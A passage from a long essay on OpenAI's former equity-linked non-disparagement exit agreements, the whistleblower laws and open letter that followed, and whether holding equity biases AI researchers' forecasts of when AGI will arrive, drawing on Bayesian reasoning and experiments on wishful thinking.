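He wrote on an online forum that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI, but did not yet know what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. Refusing to sign did not free him to reveal OpenAI's secrets, because he was still bound by the ordinary duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined. Some people on the forum proposed raising money to compensate him. Another asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the $2 million away, which is a relevant question for the many safety researchers who plan to donate much of their wealth.

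Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, because OpenAI dropped the policy a few weeks later. He couldn't have known that when he refused.

In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on its superalignment team, shortly before he would have received his first equity, worth close to $1 million. By his own account, the company offered him the equity anyway if he signed the exit papers, and he too refused. His case was closer to an ordinary severance deal than Kokotajlo's, because OpenAI was offering him equity he hadn't yet earned, while Kokotajlo stood to lose equity he already had.

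### From the first report to the release memo

Piper's first report came out on Friday, May 17, 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, had resigned earlier that week, and people were wondering why former safety staff said so little about their reasons for leaving. After publication, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When Piper asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

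Sam Altman apologised on X the next day. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said OpenAI had never used it, and promised that it never would. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that a team had already spent about a month fixing the paperwork. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

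Vox published the second report on May 22, with copies of the exit papers and details of the holding company's agreement. That evening OpenAI went further than Altman had, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from the ones they had signed, unless the clause also bound OpenAI not to criticise them. It then told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that, whether or not they had signed, "OpenAI has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units".

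The memo's legal force was less clear. The release could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, and the memo came from OpenAI alone. In some versions, OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than releasing people from it. Other versions released people from the bans on criticising OpenAI and recruiting its staff, but did not mention the secrecy requirement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received one of these. He noticed that he could now criticise the company but still had to ask permission to reveal that it had ever forbidden him to.

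Even so, the release seems to have been broad. Piper had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the change, and all of them later said OpenAI had released them. The main exceptions were people with mutual agreements, including Sutskever.

OpenAI made no such promise about tenders. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. But CNBC found at least two tenders at which former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity from OpenAI's staff. Fortune (2024) reported that current employees would have priority over former ones if people wanted to sell more than that. The rule applied to former employees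 whether or not they had criticised OpenAI, but leaving could still make equity harder to sell.

Some OpenAI staff also lost trust in the company over the episode. In early June, a resigning employee wrote on the company's internal chat that their trust in the leadership had been "completely broken". The employee asked how Altman expected people to trust him to develop AGI safely when he had failed at the more basic task of not threatening departing staff.

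### Who knew, and whether OpenAI cancelled anything

Altman's claim of ignorance is hard to reconcile with the documents. Vox noted that all three signatures on the last page of the 2023 agreement are his. The exit letter has the names of Kwon, then general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people. The release has the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

Altman's signatures make him responsible for the 60-day rule, but they don't prove he knew about it. The rule is one paragraph of dense legal text deep inside an agreement of more than 50 pages, and he could have signed it without reading it, especially if lawyers had prepared it. It is much harder to believe that Kwon and Lightcap did not know, because the exit letter states the condition in one plain sentence and the release states it in the first paragraph. OpenAI was also still issuing the old papers on April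 29, 2024, at about the time when, by Kwon's account, the team had already noticed the problem.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration saying that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice and how far he was involved (Fortune, 2025). People make declarations to American federal courts under penalty of perjury, which gives the accusation some weight, but Markov had moved to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. The documents are better evidence than his opinion of Altman, and they don't settle whether Altman lied.

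OpenAI has always maintained that it never cancelled any vested equity, and no former employee is publicly known to have lost any. Piper's first report said that Kokotajlo had had to surrender his equity. He had good reason to think that he had given up the money, but OpenAI had not yet taken it. He resigned in April, so his 60 days could not have run out before May 31, and OpenAI had abandoned the policy by May 22.

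The threat could have done harm even though OpenAI never carried it out. Piper reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure and signed. OpenAI therefore had no need to cancel their units.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether the release would have been enforceable. Contract law generally requires each side to give the other something new, and OpenAI was offering people units they already owned. It also disfavors surprising terms, and few recruits would have guessed that a "general release" would ban them from criticising the company for life. But a departing employee would have had to make these arguments in private arbitration, and the release required the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. No one is known to have tried before OpenAI withdrew the clause.

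### Calls for a right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while working at a frontier AI company. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

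The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers of AI are not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their vested equity.
2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body.
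3. A culture that lets staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The fourth was the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called it "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings for fear they might publicise what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said colleagues there had asked for her view on the ethics of product launches, knowing that her answer might delay one.

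The letter bound nobody, but OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. The rest of the campaign moved to regulators and legislators.

### The SEC complaint and whistleblower law

By July 2024, whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a July 1 letter to the SEC's chair that asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. The SEC pays rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties. OpenAI's exit release let former staff talk to agencies but made them give up certain payments, and its wording leaves unclear whether these included the SEC's rewards.

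Senator Charles Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about the complaint on August 1. He asked for copies of any revised agreements, the number of times staff had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and a list of SEC investigations into the company since 2023. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, and it is not clear what came of the complaint.

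Grassley then introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. The bill would protect people who report violations of the law or security weaknesses involving AI. An employee whose company retaliated could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. Grassley's office said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill was needed because AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements deter current and former staff from going to the government.

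Twenty-two groups later wrote in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), updated in June 2026, shows the bill still with the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of the current session in January 2027.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which should include many safety staff. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way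 to report concerns internally.

Neither measure would have fully given Kokotajlo what he wanted, because both protect only reports to the authorities or to people inside the company. The release already allowed staff to go to government agencies, at least on paper, and mainly took away their freedom to criticise OpenAI in public. Whether a former employee can publish an essay arguing that a company is unprepared for AGI still depends mostly on their contract.

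### Other companies' agreements

Piper said at the time that the other leading AI companies had no similar policies. This appears to be right about vested equity, but Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June after the revelations about OpenAI, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

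McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed such a clause was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. So some former Anthropic staff may also have believed they couldn't explain their silence. But they had accepted the clause in return for severance pay, and anyone who turned it down kept all their vested equity. In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to keep such clauses secret.

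A company's power over former staff also depends on whether its shares trade publicly. Former Google DeepMind employees can sell their vested Alphabet stock without the company's help, and former Anthropic employees will be able to do the same once their lock-up ends. Former OpenAI employees now hold ordinary stock but still depend on the company to arrange sales and decide who can take part.

### A threat to speech

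Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $2 million, like the holding in the earlier example. The owner of that holding might gain $400 by talking up near-term AGI, but would lose 5,000 times as much if a statement led OpenAI to cancel the equity. Even if the owner saw only a 1% chance of that, the expected loss would be $20,000. The old agreements therefore gave even an ordinary researcher a very strong financial reason not to criticise OpenAI.

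Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had signed the release. But she said that, as far as she could recall, the risk of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, and she had sold all of it in 2023. She had also assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, researchers held back from criticism mainly for three other reasons, which OpenAI's change of policy did not remove: they had promised confidentiality, they feared that a company would stop cooperating with them or make life harder for their colleagues, and they wanted people to see them as neutral experts.

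The threat gave researchers who privately thought OpenAI was reckless a reason to keep quiet, but no evidence that they were wrong. It also didn't reward any particular timeline. A former employee could have lost all their vested equity for saying that AGI would arrive in 2027 and OpenAI wasn't ready for it, or for saying that AGI was 30 years away and OpenAI's technology was a dead end. Either prediction would have been safe without the criticism.

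Achiam made a similar point about current staff when he objected to the open letter. He said that people at the frontier companies had talked constantly and publicly about the chance that AI would kill everyone, that their leaders had supported this, and that the one thing they must not do was share confidential information. Achiam still worked at OpenAI, so he was not a neutral source, but the public record supports him on this. OpenAI had said on a recruitment page for the superalignment team that superintelligence could arrive this decade and might lead to human extinction.

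An AGI timeline did come up in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He said OpenAI accused him of leaking confidential information in a document he had shared with outside researchers, and that the only example it gave was a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. He replied that the superalignment team's planning dates were already public. If his account is accurate, OpenAI objected to him sharing what it considered an internal plan, not to how early or late the dates were.

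The agreements could still have distorted the range of timelines that the public heard, but it is hard to say in which direction. If the former employees with the most serious complaints were those who expected AGI soonest, silencing them would have made short timelines seem rarer among people who had left OpenAI. If those employees had mostly become disillusioned with the technology, silencing them would have hidden long timelines instead.

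## What it would mean for equity to bias a timeline

OpenAI's old exit agreements penalised former staff for criticising the company, regardless of when they expected AGI to arrive. A more common worry is that ordinary equity, with no threat attached, might lead researchers to expect AGI sooner than they otherwise would, or to say that they do. Testing this requires first deciding what to compare their forecasts with.

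### The cash-paid twin

Suppose identical twins join a frontier AI company as safety researchers on the same day. One gets $2 million in equity and the other gets $2 million in cash, on the same schedule. They have the same training, go to the same meetings, see the same unreleased results and eat lunch with the same colleagues. Any difference between their timelines is the bias the equity causes.

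The twin must not invest the cash in the company or in other AI stocks, because that would recreate the stake. The comparison also works best while the share price is roughly flat, because wealth itself might change a person's outlook. If the price rises tenfold, the researcher has $20 million and the twin still has $2 million.

Equity can affect what a researcher believes and what they say by different amounts, so each needs its own comparison. Suppose that after two years, the researcher's twin without equity privately gives AGI by 2030 a 35% chance, and says so when asked. The researcher privately gives it 40% but tells journalists 50%. Equity has then raised the researcher's private estimate by 5 percentage points and the public one by 15. The researcher knows about the 10 points of exaggeration but probably hasn't noticed the other five. Equity might instead change only what the researcher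 says, or push the dates later.

A biased forecast can still be more accurate than an unbiased one. If AGI arrives in 2029, the researcher's 40% will look better than the twin's 35%, even though money produced the difference.

The comparison deliberately leaves out the other pressures of working at an AI company. Both twins depend on the company for a salary, have friends there and enjoy the status of the job. Someone who spends every day with people who expect AGI soon may start to expect it too, and this could easily be a stronger influence than equity. But it acts on both twins, so paying everyone in cash wouldn't remove it. Comparing company staff with university professors reveals little about equity, because the two groups also differ in their colleagues, access to unreleased models and reasons for choosing their employer.

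Such twins are hypothetical, and real people are poor substitutes for them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of the equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, a previous employer.

### Five routes to short timelines among staff

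Motivated reasoning is the only one of the five routes that changes what a researcher believes. It can happen even though a private change of mind doesn't raise the share price, because it requires only a conclusion that would be pleasant if it were true. Someone with $2 million of unsold stock might check a paper that reports a slowdown in AI progress for errors, but accept one that reports a breakthrough without checking. They usually wouldn't notice that they had treated the papers differently, so a researcher could sincerely say they never think about their equity and still be biased by it.

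Deliberate promotion means stating a shorter timeline than one believes, to raise the share price. Founders have by far the most to gain from this. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. The timing is weak evidence of deliberate promotion, because investors had probably been negotiating for longer than 17 days, and because Amodei's much more optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* also came out while Anthropic was raising money, in 2024.

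Equity might also keep people silent. A researcher who privately expects AGI in 2050 may not want to say so in front of colleagues whose savings depend on optimism about AI. Some of this silence would occur even without a financial motive. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about 2050 and expect human-level AI in different decades of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so someone who collected predictions from the books would find only early dates.

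Selection happens when people decide where to work. Someone who expects AGI soon values the same equity more highly than a doubter does. If another employer offers both of them the equity's market price in cash, the believer will tend to take the equity and the doubter the cash.

The same thinking affects who stays. A doubter who values unvested equity at 60% of its market price is easier for a competitor to hire away and more likely to sell everything at the first tender offer and leave.

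| Route | Effect on one person's held timeline | Effect on one person's voiced timeline | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Shorter | Shorter | Private forecasts shorten as a person's stake grows and lengthen after they sell |
| Deliberate promotion | None | Shorter | Public forecasts are shorter than anonymous ones, above all among founders and before funding rounds |
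| Silence | None | Missing | People voice doubts once they have sold their equity or left |
| Selection into the company | None | None | Recruits already have shorter timelines than other researchers on their first day |
| Departure of doubters | None | None | People who leave had longer timelines than their colleagues while they still worked there |

Most researchers at a company can end up with short timelines because of who joins and who leaves, even if equity never changes anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 people do AI research and 300 of them expect AGI by 2030. A frontier company recruits 20% of those 300 and 5% of the other 700, which gives it 60 believers and 35 doubters. Over the next two years, 10% of the believers and 40% of the doubters leave, so 54 believers and 21 doubters remain. Now 72% of the company's researchers expect AGI by 2030, compared with 30% of the field.

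None of the thousand researchers has changed their timeline. Each of the remaining 75 would expect AGI on the same date if the company had paid them in cash, so equity has not biased their individual timelines. But an outsider who treated the 72% as the view of experts in general would be badly misled. Equity may not have caused the sorting, either, since people also prefer to work for a company whose mission makes sense to them.

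AI researchers were probably sorting themselves in this way long before they could become rich from equity. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that, in an early collection of public predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. The samples were small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. AI Impacts also conceded that AGI researchers' expertise might explain the gap. Frontier company staff may likewise know something that others don't, because they often see new models months before anyone else.

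Several observations in the table fit more than one route. If a former employee announces a long timeline the week after resigning, they may have believed this all along and kept quiet, or they may have changed their mind once the stock no longer mattered to them. Distinguishing the two would require that person's private forecasts from before and after the resignation.

### The argument, premise by premise

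The argument that equity shortens timelines needs five premises, and each faces a serious objection. People who make the argument tend to skip several steps.

1. Safety staff have a large part of their wealth in unsold company equity. Many clearly do, especially at Anthropic. But a recent recruit may have nothing vested, and a veteran elsewhere may already have sold most of theirs. Some people have pledged most of their equity to charity. This weakens the personal motive, though a donor would still like to have more to give.

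2. The equity gains value when investors think AGI is closer. It might not, if investors expect someone else to take most of the profits from AGI, or if they care mainly about the next two years' revenue.

3. A stake in a conclusion changes what people believe or say. For beliefs, the main objection is that a shareholder has good reason to be accurate. They have to decide when to sell, and someone who has talked themselves into expecting AGI by 2028 may hold on too long and lose most of their money. People do sometimes deceive themselves even when it costs them, but how often is an empirical question, and the best experiments on it come from other fields.

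4. The change affects the date. A shareholder has other things to be wrong about that are at least as comforting, such as their company's lead over its competitors or the safety of its models. If AGI arrives in 2028 but a competitor builds it, Anthropic's shareholders may gain nothing. An Anthropic researcher who reasons towards profit might therefore overrate Anthropic and have a perfectly sensible timeline.

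5. The change is big enough to matter. Many safety researchers think AGI could kill them and their families, and to them a late date would be better news than any rise in the share price. The twin has the same fear, so it doesn't cancel the bias, but next to it the effect of equity could be too small to detect. Many staff also had strong views about AI before they had any equity.

The blogger Scott Alexander gathers evidence of these earlier views in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He notes that Amodei was already debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Researchers outside the companies are worried too. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, mostly academics, and over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. This is strong evidence against the theory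 Alexander disputes, that companies invented the danger to boost their stock, but we can infer much less from it about timelines. Someone could have worried about AI since 2013 while expecting AGI around 2060, and equity might since have moved their estimate earlier without affecting the worry.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). But equity could still have an effect if a premise is false. For example, if investors came to believe that a government would seize the gains from AGI, the same motives would favour later dates.

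### "Soon and safe" or "soon and dangerous"

Safety staff rarely announce a date by itself. They often add a warning, which may lower the share price that the date would raise.

In early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its leaders talked openly about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same article quotes a warning from inside the industry that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A few days later, three AI chief executives agreed that frontier model development should slow down.

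When markets opened on Monday, September 14, investors sold shares in chipmakers. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, Advanced Micro Devices fell 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk fell about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index fell 1%. But Tiarsmith's *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (2026) reported that shares in those three companies rose that morning. Investors may have thought that a slower race would mean fewer chip sales for Nvidia and lower costs for the companies that buy the chips.

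If so, a call to slow down made Google DeepMind's staff briefly richer, since they hold Alphabet stock. This is only one morning's trading, and share prices move for many reasons. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had gone public by then, so nobody knows how the news would have affected their shares.

Anthropic described the same tension to investors in its prospectus. It said its success depends largely on building the best frontier models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But it warned that its models could improve too quickly for its safety measures to keep up, which could increase "the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

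Speaking about the danger could also hurt Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company thinks its public positions on safety might lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in government contracts. It says it will keep speaking out anyway. Lawyers write the risk sections of IPO filings to cover almost anything that could go wrong, and they don't attach probabilities. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic thinks a backlash is possible, but not how much it might cost.

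In a rough calculation, the $2 million holding in the earlier example gains $40,000 when investors raise their probability of AGI by 2030 by one percentage point. Suppose a government-imposed pause in AI development would cut the holding to $1 million. A warning that raises the probability of AGI by one point would then make the holder poorer if it also raised the chance of a pause by more than about 3.8 points. Nobody knows how much a warning would change either probability, so nobody can say whether arguing that AGI is "soon and dangerous" would raise or lower the value of the holding.

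Some critics think warnings raise share prices in other ways. Alexander lists three versions of the theory: an AI that could kill everyone sounds clever enough to run a business, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and strict rules might leave the market to a few large companies. Alexander rejects all three. David Krueger, an AI researcher, also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false", according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. But Krueger allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate the risks to hype their products.

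For most shareholders the most profitable message is probably "soon and safe", which leads investors to expect large profits and gives governments no reason to step in. If a backlash already looks likely, it may be more profitable to play down both how soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and to describe AI as a useful office tool. A researcher with a large stake who says AGI is coming soon and could kill everyone is not obviously saying what would most benefit that stake. If equity distorts that researcher's judgement, the distortion may be easier to find in their estimate of the danger than in their timeline.

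### How far a biased witness should move a reader

Suppose that a reader gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 0.3, and asks an unbiased expert whether it will happen. If AGI really is coming by then, the expert says yes with probability 0.8. If it isn't, the expert still says yes with probability 0.3, because experts make mistakes. After hearing a yes, the reader's probability should be

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.53

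Now suppose that the expert has equity, and that half of all equity holders would say yes whatever the evidence. The reader can't tell which half this one belongs to. The chance of a yes is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if AGI is coming, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it isn't. The same yes now moves the reader only to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.65) = 0.27 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 0.37

A no from an equity holder is as informative as a no from an unbiased expert, because only holders who are answering honestly ever say no. Equity holders say no half as often, but a no from either lowers the reader's probability to about 0.11 (0.06 ÷ 0.55 for the unbiased expert, 0.03 ÷ 0.275 for the equity holder).

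If the holders' answers were independent, three yeses from them would move the reader as far as one from an unbiased expert. But the answers of colleagues who read the same internal results and talk to each other every day are far from independent, so even thirty yeses might move the reader little further than three.

Readers make a different mistake if doubters keep quiet instead of saying yes. Each yes is still as strong evidence as it would be if everyone spoke, but the tally of yeses and noes is misleading. Suppose that AGI isn't coming by 2030, and that 30 of a company's 100 researchers would say it is and 70 would say it isn't. If half of the doubters say nothing, the reader hears 30 yeses and 35 noes and concludes that the experts are almost evenly split.

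The one-half in the calculation is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If every equity holder would say yes regardless, a yes is no evidence and the reader stays at 0.3. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, comes close to this view of the companies' warnings, arguing that people should ignore whatever the companies say about AI risk. rahulxyz cites as evidence that chief executives signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and then developed AI faster than before. This is a fair reason to doubt the executives, but a weaker one to doubt each of the thousands of people who work for them. A reader who ignored everyone would also discard the noes.

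The calculation also assumes that the reader knows which answer benefits equity holders. If a backlash made short timelines bad for the share price, a researcher's "yes" to a short timeline would keep its full weight and a "no" would lose some.

All of this applies to testimony, where the reader relies on someone's word. An argument is different, because the reader can check it. If an equity holder claims that AI systems can complete tasks twice as long as they could last year, and publishes the data, the data are just as good as if the cash-paid twin had published them. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that people can't find out whether AI is on course to kill everyone by debating what executives are scheming.

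The researcher's equity stake still matters a little, because the researcher chose which data to show. A careful reader would look for tests the researcher left out. Some claims at frontier companies also rest on models that nobody outside the company has seen, so the reader has to rely on the researcher's word and give it less weight.

### Outsiders with a stake

The twin comparison also applies to people outside the frontier companies who can profit from a forecast. Suppose a consultant earns $500,000 a year by telling businesses that AI is overhyped, and the consultant's twin earns the same amount whatever the twin predicts. If the consultant expects AGI later than the twin does, money has biased the consultant's timeline.

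In the consultant's case, a no carries less weight. Suppose half of such people would say no to AGI by 2030 whatever the evidence. A no then lowers the reader's probability from 0.3 to about 0.23, rather than to 0.11, as it would without this bias. A yes still carries full weight and raises the probability to 0.53.

Such stakes can be large. Alexander points out that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried about the dangers, runs a $3 billion AI company. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups, who have their own reasons for wanting AI to stay unregulated, have helped spread the claim that AI warnings are a paid influence campaign. Johnston grants that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. A charity that works to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it harder to raise money if its staff decided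 that AGI was 50 years away, even if none of them owned stock.

One person can have stakes on both sides. Andrew Ho's warning that the AI companies were overvalued went against Ho's interest as an OpenAI shareholder but suited Ho's new business. A listener who knew about only one of these stakes would have given the warning too much or too little credit.

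## What other fields show about money and forecasts

Nobody has randomly paid some of a company's AI researchers in equity and the rest in cash, then compared their timelines. But in small experiments in other fields, psychologists and economists have randomly given people a stake in an outcome and asked them to predict it. Economists have also studied the forecasts that Google's staff, many of whom held its stock, made about the company.

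### A stake in a judge's ruling

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 MBA students negotiate a mock lawsuit in pairs. The students were randomly assigned to play either a plaintiff claiming $100,000 after a road accident or the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, then predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading those pages. They earned money or course credit if they came close. They then had half an hour to settle, and the outcome counted towards their grades.

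In the 26 pairs that negotiated without special help, plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. Nine of these pairs failed to settle and had to accept the judge's ruling, after paying more in legal fees than an early settlement would have cost them.

The other 23 pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before making their predictions. Their average gap was $4,676, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and all but one pair settled. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. An AI researcher who knows that equity can distort judgement may therefore be no better protected than one who has never thought about it. Writing out the best case for a late AGI date might help more, although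 nobody has tested this.

Unlike AI researchers, the plaintiffs and defendants were preparing to argue for their side. They may have remembered the helpful evidence better because they expected to need it. That could have biased their predictions even if they had nothing to gain from the ruling.

### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, removed this problem by giving participants a stake but nobody to argue with. The 145 participants were Oxford students, none of whom studied economics, business or finance. Each looked at 12 charts that were labelled as wheat prices but actually showed old share prices, and predicted a price between £4,000 and £16,000 for a later date.

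In half of the sessions, participants were "farmers", who received £1 for every £1,000 by which the final price exceeded £4,000. In the other half, they were "bakers", who received £1 for every £1,000 by which the price fell below £16,000. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Predictions had no effect on the price, so the best strategy for both groups was to forecast as accurately as possible.

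Farmers predicted prices that were £452 higher on average, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. That figure excludes 13 people who admitted afterwards that they had sometimes misreported their best guess. Including them reduces the gap to £390. Some participants were probably hedging. A cautious farmer might predict a lower price than they really expected, to collect the accuracy bonus if the wheat sold badly. Hedging hides wishful thinking, so the true difference in beliefs may have been larger than the measured one.

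The £452 gap between farmers and bakers is 3.8% of the £12,000 range. The two groups had opposite stakes, so if they were equally biased, each was off by about 1.9%. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an AI researcher with equity, because an otherwise identical researcher paid in cash would have no stake. For a researcher who considers AGI dates spread over 20 years, 1.9% would be between four and five months.

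This conversion shows how modest the effect was, but it can't be used to estimate the effect at AI companies. A farmer could gain at most £12 from the price. The holder of $2 million of stock in the earlier example would be $4 million richer with AGI than without it, which is roughly 200,000 times the farmer's maximum gain. When Mayraz halved the stakes in two sessions, the gap fell from £495 to £260, but there were too few participants to rule out chance. The bias can't keep growing in proportion to the money, or every millionaire shareholder would be certain of success, but nobody knows where it levels off.

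Mayraz also compared the gap under different conditions:

| Condition | How much higher farmers' predictions were |
|---|---|
| Accuracy bonus of up to £1 | £298 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £2 | £569 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £5 | £645 |
| Charts on which participants felt more certain | £269 |
| Charts on which participants felt less certain | £635 |
| Less confident participants | £276 |
| More confident participants | £628 |

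The bonus figures bear on the objection that shareholders can't afford to fool themselves. One theory of wishful thinking supports the objection. It holds that people enjoy hopeful beliefs but give some of them up when mistakes become expensive. On this theory, the average prediction moves in the profitable direction by

shift = c × κ × σ² ÷ α

where κ is how much the person gains for each unit that the price moves in their favour, σ² is the variance of their forecast (a measure of how uncertain they are), α is the size of the accuracy bonus, and c depends on how much they enjoy hoping. Multiplying the bonus by five should cut the bias to a fifth.

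Mayraz's own theory is that the stake distorts the belief as it forms, before the person can weigh any costs. The formula is then

shift = ψ × κ × σ²

where ψ is the person's general tendency towards optimism. The bonus doesn't appear, so increasing it should make no difference. The results fit this theory better. The increase from £298 to £645 may well be chance, because each figure is imprecise, but the results are clearly inconsistent with a fall to a fifth. Even so, the £5 bonus was less than half of what the price itself could pay. An AI company's shareholders have a much stronger reason to be accurate than any of these students had.

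Both theories predict more bias when people are more uncertain. If two researchers have equal stakes, but the standard deviation is five years for one's timeline and ten for the other's, the second researcher's bias should be four times as large. Mayraz points out that people with a lot at stake usually look for better information, which narrows their uncertainty and reduces the bias. But when well-informed experts still disagree, much of the uncertainty must be impossible to remove by further study. This is much more true of AGI timelines than of next quarter's sales.

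### Guesses and bets that look like beliefs

Other psychologists have found wishful thinking surprisingly hard to produce. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu argued in 1995 that the early experiments had shown only wishful betting. People staked more on outcomes they wanted, but they judged those outcomes about as likely as everyone else did.

Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reached a similarly cautious view in a 2007 meta-analysis. Most of the evidence that wanting an outcome makes people expect it came from games in which people guessed whether the next card would win them money. The evidence was much weaker when people had to state a probability. Someone who has no idea which card is coming may as well guess the one they would like.

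The same thing could happen when a journalist asks an AI researcher to name the year AGI will arrive. If the researcher thinks any year from 2028 to 2045 is plausible, a single year is close to a guess, and it may lean towards the profitable end even if the researcher's underlying probabilities are unbiased. Asking for the chance of AGI by 2030 leaves less room for this bias.

Mayraz's students were more biased if they were more confident in their predictions or thought that people can predict market prices. This is some evidence against the possibility that the students, who also named a single number, were only guessing, because guessing should have produced the most bias among the least confident. The differences narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance, so they don't rule it out.

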